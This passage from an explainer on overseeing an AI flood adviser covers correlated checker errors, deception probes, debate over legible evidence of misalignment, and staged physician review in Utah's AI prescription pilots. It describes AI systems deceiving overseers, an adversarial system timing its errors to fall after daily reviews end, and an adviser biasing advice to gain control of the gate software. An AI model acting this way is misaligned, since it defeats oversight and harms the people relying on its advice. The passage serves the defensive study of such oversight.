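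A second check also adds false alarms. The table covers the same 10,000 answers, on the assumption that each check wrongly flags 5% of good answers, independently of the other.

| | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 495 |
| Two checks with independent misses | 1 | 965 |
| Two checks, the second missing 60% of what the first missed | 6 | 965 |

With overlapping misses, the city would have to deal with 470 more false alarms to catch four more bad answers.

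Both checks can miss the same error when they share a blind spot. Suppose one language model reads the adviser's reasoning and a copy of it reviews the sixty pages. If the model does not account for the river water that a closed barrier traps, neither check will catch that the adviser left out the river. Using two different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap was also larger among more accurate models, so if the city buys better checkers, their errors may overlap more.

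Using a checker with a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge, language models and decision models, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning. The cause could be similar training, overly literal reading of the grading rules, or unwritten conventions, but the data could not separate these.

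Gorbett and colleagues asked whether looking inside models gives a more independent opinion than reading what they write. They had 15 open models judge whether the same claims were true, and took each model's verdict both from its text and from a probe on its activations. Two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims in their text, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

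Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. The formula explains why the benefit is small. If two checks each miss 10% of false claims, cutting their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one check's miss rate instead lowers them to 2.9%. A buyer who has to choose should therefore often prefer a more accurate checker to one whose errors are less correlated with the other checker's.

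Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. The city can ask two checkers, separately, whether "the barrier costs more than the walls" is true and whether "the barrier does not cost more than the walls" is true. If both checkers accept both sentences, they share an error. In an example by Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers both accept the false sentence in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The six contradictions are visible, but the other four errors look like correct verdicts. Checkers that have learned to be consistent will rarely accept both sentences, however often they are wrong.

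These experiments compared AI systems judging the same claims. A monitor and an evaluator can differ more than those systems did, because they can examine different evidence. A model that reads the chain of thought and an engineer who checks the tide records are unlikely to both overlook the same misread gauge. The city loses this advantage if the engineer reads the monitor's report first, so each should write down a verdict before seeing the other's.

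This arithmetic does not apply to an adversarial adviser that can predict both checks. In that case, a second check helps only by making it harder for the adviser to find a bad answer that passes both.

### Acting on a warning from inside the system

Monitoring and evaluation can also give conflicting results. For example, a probe might indicate that the adviser represents its own case for the barrier as false, while the engineers find nothing wrong with the sixty pages.

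Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that a warning like this probably won't persuade people to do anything drastic, such as withdrawing a valuable system. In one example, a tool that reads a system's internals predicts that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the harm would come about, even after somebody explains it. Greenblatt doubts that they would respond strongly even if the tool had excellent support from theory and experiment. The evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

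This claim is about what convinces people, but an overseer also needs to know what to believe. In a reply to Greenblatt's 2025 post, Aaron Scher thought the conclusion was probably right but poorly argued, and suggested testing it against past responses to other risks, such as the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He added that evidence can be useful to people who want correct beliefs even if it would never sway the public. Greenblatt agrees and lists several uses for such evidence. Staff who believe the warning can tighten their own precautions, and researchers can use the detector to study how to remove the fault. People can also commit in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to a particular response if the detector finds the fault.

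Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an alarm from a good probe would start an investigation. People could use what they learned from the system's internals to find an input that makes it misbehave visibly, or discover that the alarm was false. Greenblatt also recommends looking for such inputs but warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. An overseer should therefore report how many inputs she tried. Shah's plan is also harder to apply to the flood adviser, because its misbehaviour might consist of one biased judgement about the next fifty years, which would not look like misbehaviour on any input.

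Francesca Gomez's reply is stronger because it covers the case in which no visible sign of a problem ever appears. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because of a pattern in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, since such patterns have been reliable signs of illness in the past. Gomez thought that if a probe had been as reliable on systems whose misbehaviour people could recognise, people might act on its warning about a system they could no longer follow. She was only mildly optimistic that anyone would establish such a link between a probe's readings and misbehaviour, and she expected people who did not want to find a problem to dismiss the warning.

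The analogy shows that internal evidence can be enough in principle, but not that today's probes deserve as much trust as EEGs. Doctors can compare EEG patterns with the later histories of many patients, whereas researchers have mostly tested deception probes on models they had trained or told to deceive. If a fault shows up only in advanced systems, researchers might have no past cases to compare it with.

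How much evidence the city needs before acting on a warning also depends on the response it is considering. Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is deceiving it about the barrier, and then a probe with a 5% false alarm rate gives a warning. A deceptive recommendation would cost the city $100 million. An independent design costs $20 million and would reveal the deception, so it is worth buying if the chance of deception after the warning is above 20%. Rejecting the barrier outright would lose $150 million in benefits if the recommendation was honest, so it makes sense only if that chance is above 60%.

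| Share of deceptive advisers the probe catches | Chance of deception after the warning | Buy the independent design? | Reject the barrier outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 40% | Yes | No |

The engineers don't know which row applies to them, but they should buy the independent design in either case. They could agree to this before they run the probe, when nobody knows whether the result will suit the mayor. Greenblatt's doubts apply mainly to the last column, where the city would have to give up something valuable because of a signal it can't explain to its residents.

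### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that reduces human evaluation of an AI system's decisions in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can get a first prescription for acne from Nolla Health's app without visiting a doctor. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from a pre-approved set of treatments applied to the skin, so, like a low-bandwidth oracle, it has few ways to give a dangerous answer. It does not handle severe acne.

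Utah wanted evidence about the system before it went into use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has applicants supply a working version that officials can test and attack, and a list of the test cases the company used for its own red-teaming. Practising physicians and dermatologists also reviewed the design of the acne programme. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but this figure does not show how many of the other recommendations were mistakes.

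Physicians then evaluate the prescriptions themselves, in the three stages that Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, physicians review a sample every week.

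If a share e of prescriptions is wrong and a physician reviews n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This assumes that each patient has one prescription, errors occur independently, and the physician recognises every error.

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | 100 reviews | 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

If 1% of the app's prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 reviews could easily find no errors, but 500 would almost certainly find at least one. If 0.1% were wrong, even 500 reviews would more likely than not find none. After 500 reviews without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 10,000 people used the app, that could mean 60 wrong prescriptions.

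An earlier Utah pilot required more reviews. It lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and later review of the next 1,000. If the system's error rate were 0.1%, those 1,250 reviews would have a 71% chance of including at least one error. The larger number of reviews seems reasonable, because a mistake with a diabetes drug can do much more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

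Physicians' verdicts are an imperfect standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when a physician reviewing a renewal asked for more information, a second physician usually disagreed with the request. When the system declined to renew a prescription, 31% of physicians thought it was too cautious. If reviewers of the acne prescriptions noticed only 80% of errors, the chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 reviews, at a 1% error rate, would fall from 63% to 55%.

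All these figures assume that later prescriptions come from the same process as the reviewed ones. That might not hold if the company updates its model or the app attracts patients with different skin. An adversarial system might also wait until the daily reviews end before making errors. If it made no errors for the first 500 patients and then made them 5% of the time, it would have the same perfect record at the end of the reviews as a system that never made any.

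Monitoring can rule out some of these changes. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's agreement with the company, lists software integrity checks among the expected security measures, where they apply. These checks could show that patients are still using the program the physicians reviewed, but not that it will keep behaving the same way, because a program can respond to the date or any other sign that the daily reviews have ended.

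The weekly sample gives better protection if reviewers choose it at random after the system has issued the prescriptions, as with the counterfactual oracle's random erasures. If physicians review 5% of prescriptions and recognise the bad ones, a single bad prescription has a 95% chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all of 60 bad prescriptions is only 5%. Sampling therefore limits a pattern of harm much better than a single harmful act. This is acceptable for acne because the patient can stop using the cream when somebody notices the problem.

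The flood adviser recommends a barrier only once, so the city can't review the first hundred recommendations and then sample the rest. It can, however, commit its money in stages, paying for a design, then for a wave-tank model, and only then for the foundations.

### Dividing up the flood question

The engineers can now choose suitable checks for each part of the question. There are six requirements for trusting an answer without trusting its source, and some parts meet more of them than others.

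| Part of the question | Check on the answer | Check on the adviser | If either check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Engineers repeat the sums and open the quotations | Its log shows whether it opened the price files it cites | Correct the figure and look for similar errors |
| Storm model | A second firm scores it against tide records | A monitor reads the instructions it sent to the simulation agent | Replace the model and run the storms again |
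| Gate software | A proof checker tests the code against a rule that engineers have read | Lawyers find out who would run the software | Keep the software out of the barrier |
| Waves weakened by the marsh | The city plants a trial stretch and measures | A probe looks for signs that the adviser thinks its own estimate is too low | Wait for the trial before choosing |
| Missing risks and designs | Other advisers and outside engineers look for omissions | A monitor looks in the chain of thought for options it dropped | Reopen the comparison |
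| Value of the beach and of future residents' safety | Residents argue and decide | The city compares answers with and without the mayor's preference | Keep the checked figures and ignore the recommendation |

Engineers should judge the adviser's answers on the cost and the gate software by checking them, even if a monitor reports no problems. Monitoring matters more for the storm model and the marsh, because past tides and a small trial provide little evidence about a storm larger than any on record. The adviser's reasoning might show that it chose the storm model because of the result it gave.

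Designs that the adviser leaves out are the hardest case for both monitoring and evaluation, especially as monitorability falls. To find them, the city should fund other sources of ideas, preferably ones that don't use the same model.

The city can also make the last row less dependent on the adviser's loyalty. Before asking for a recommendation, it could announce that a different company will write and run the control software for whichever defence the city builds. An adviser that wanted to run the barrier's gates would then have less reason to favour the barrier.
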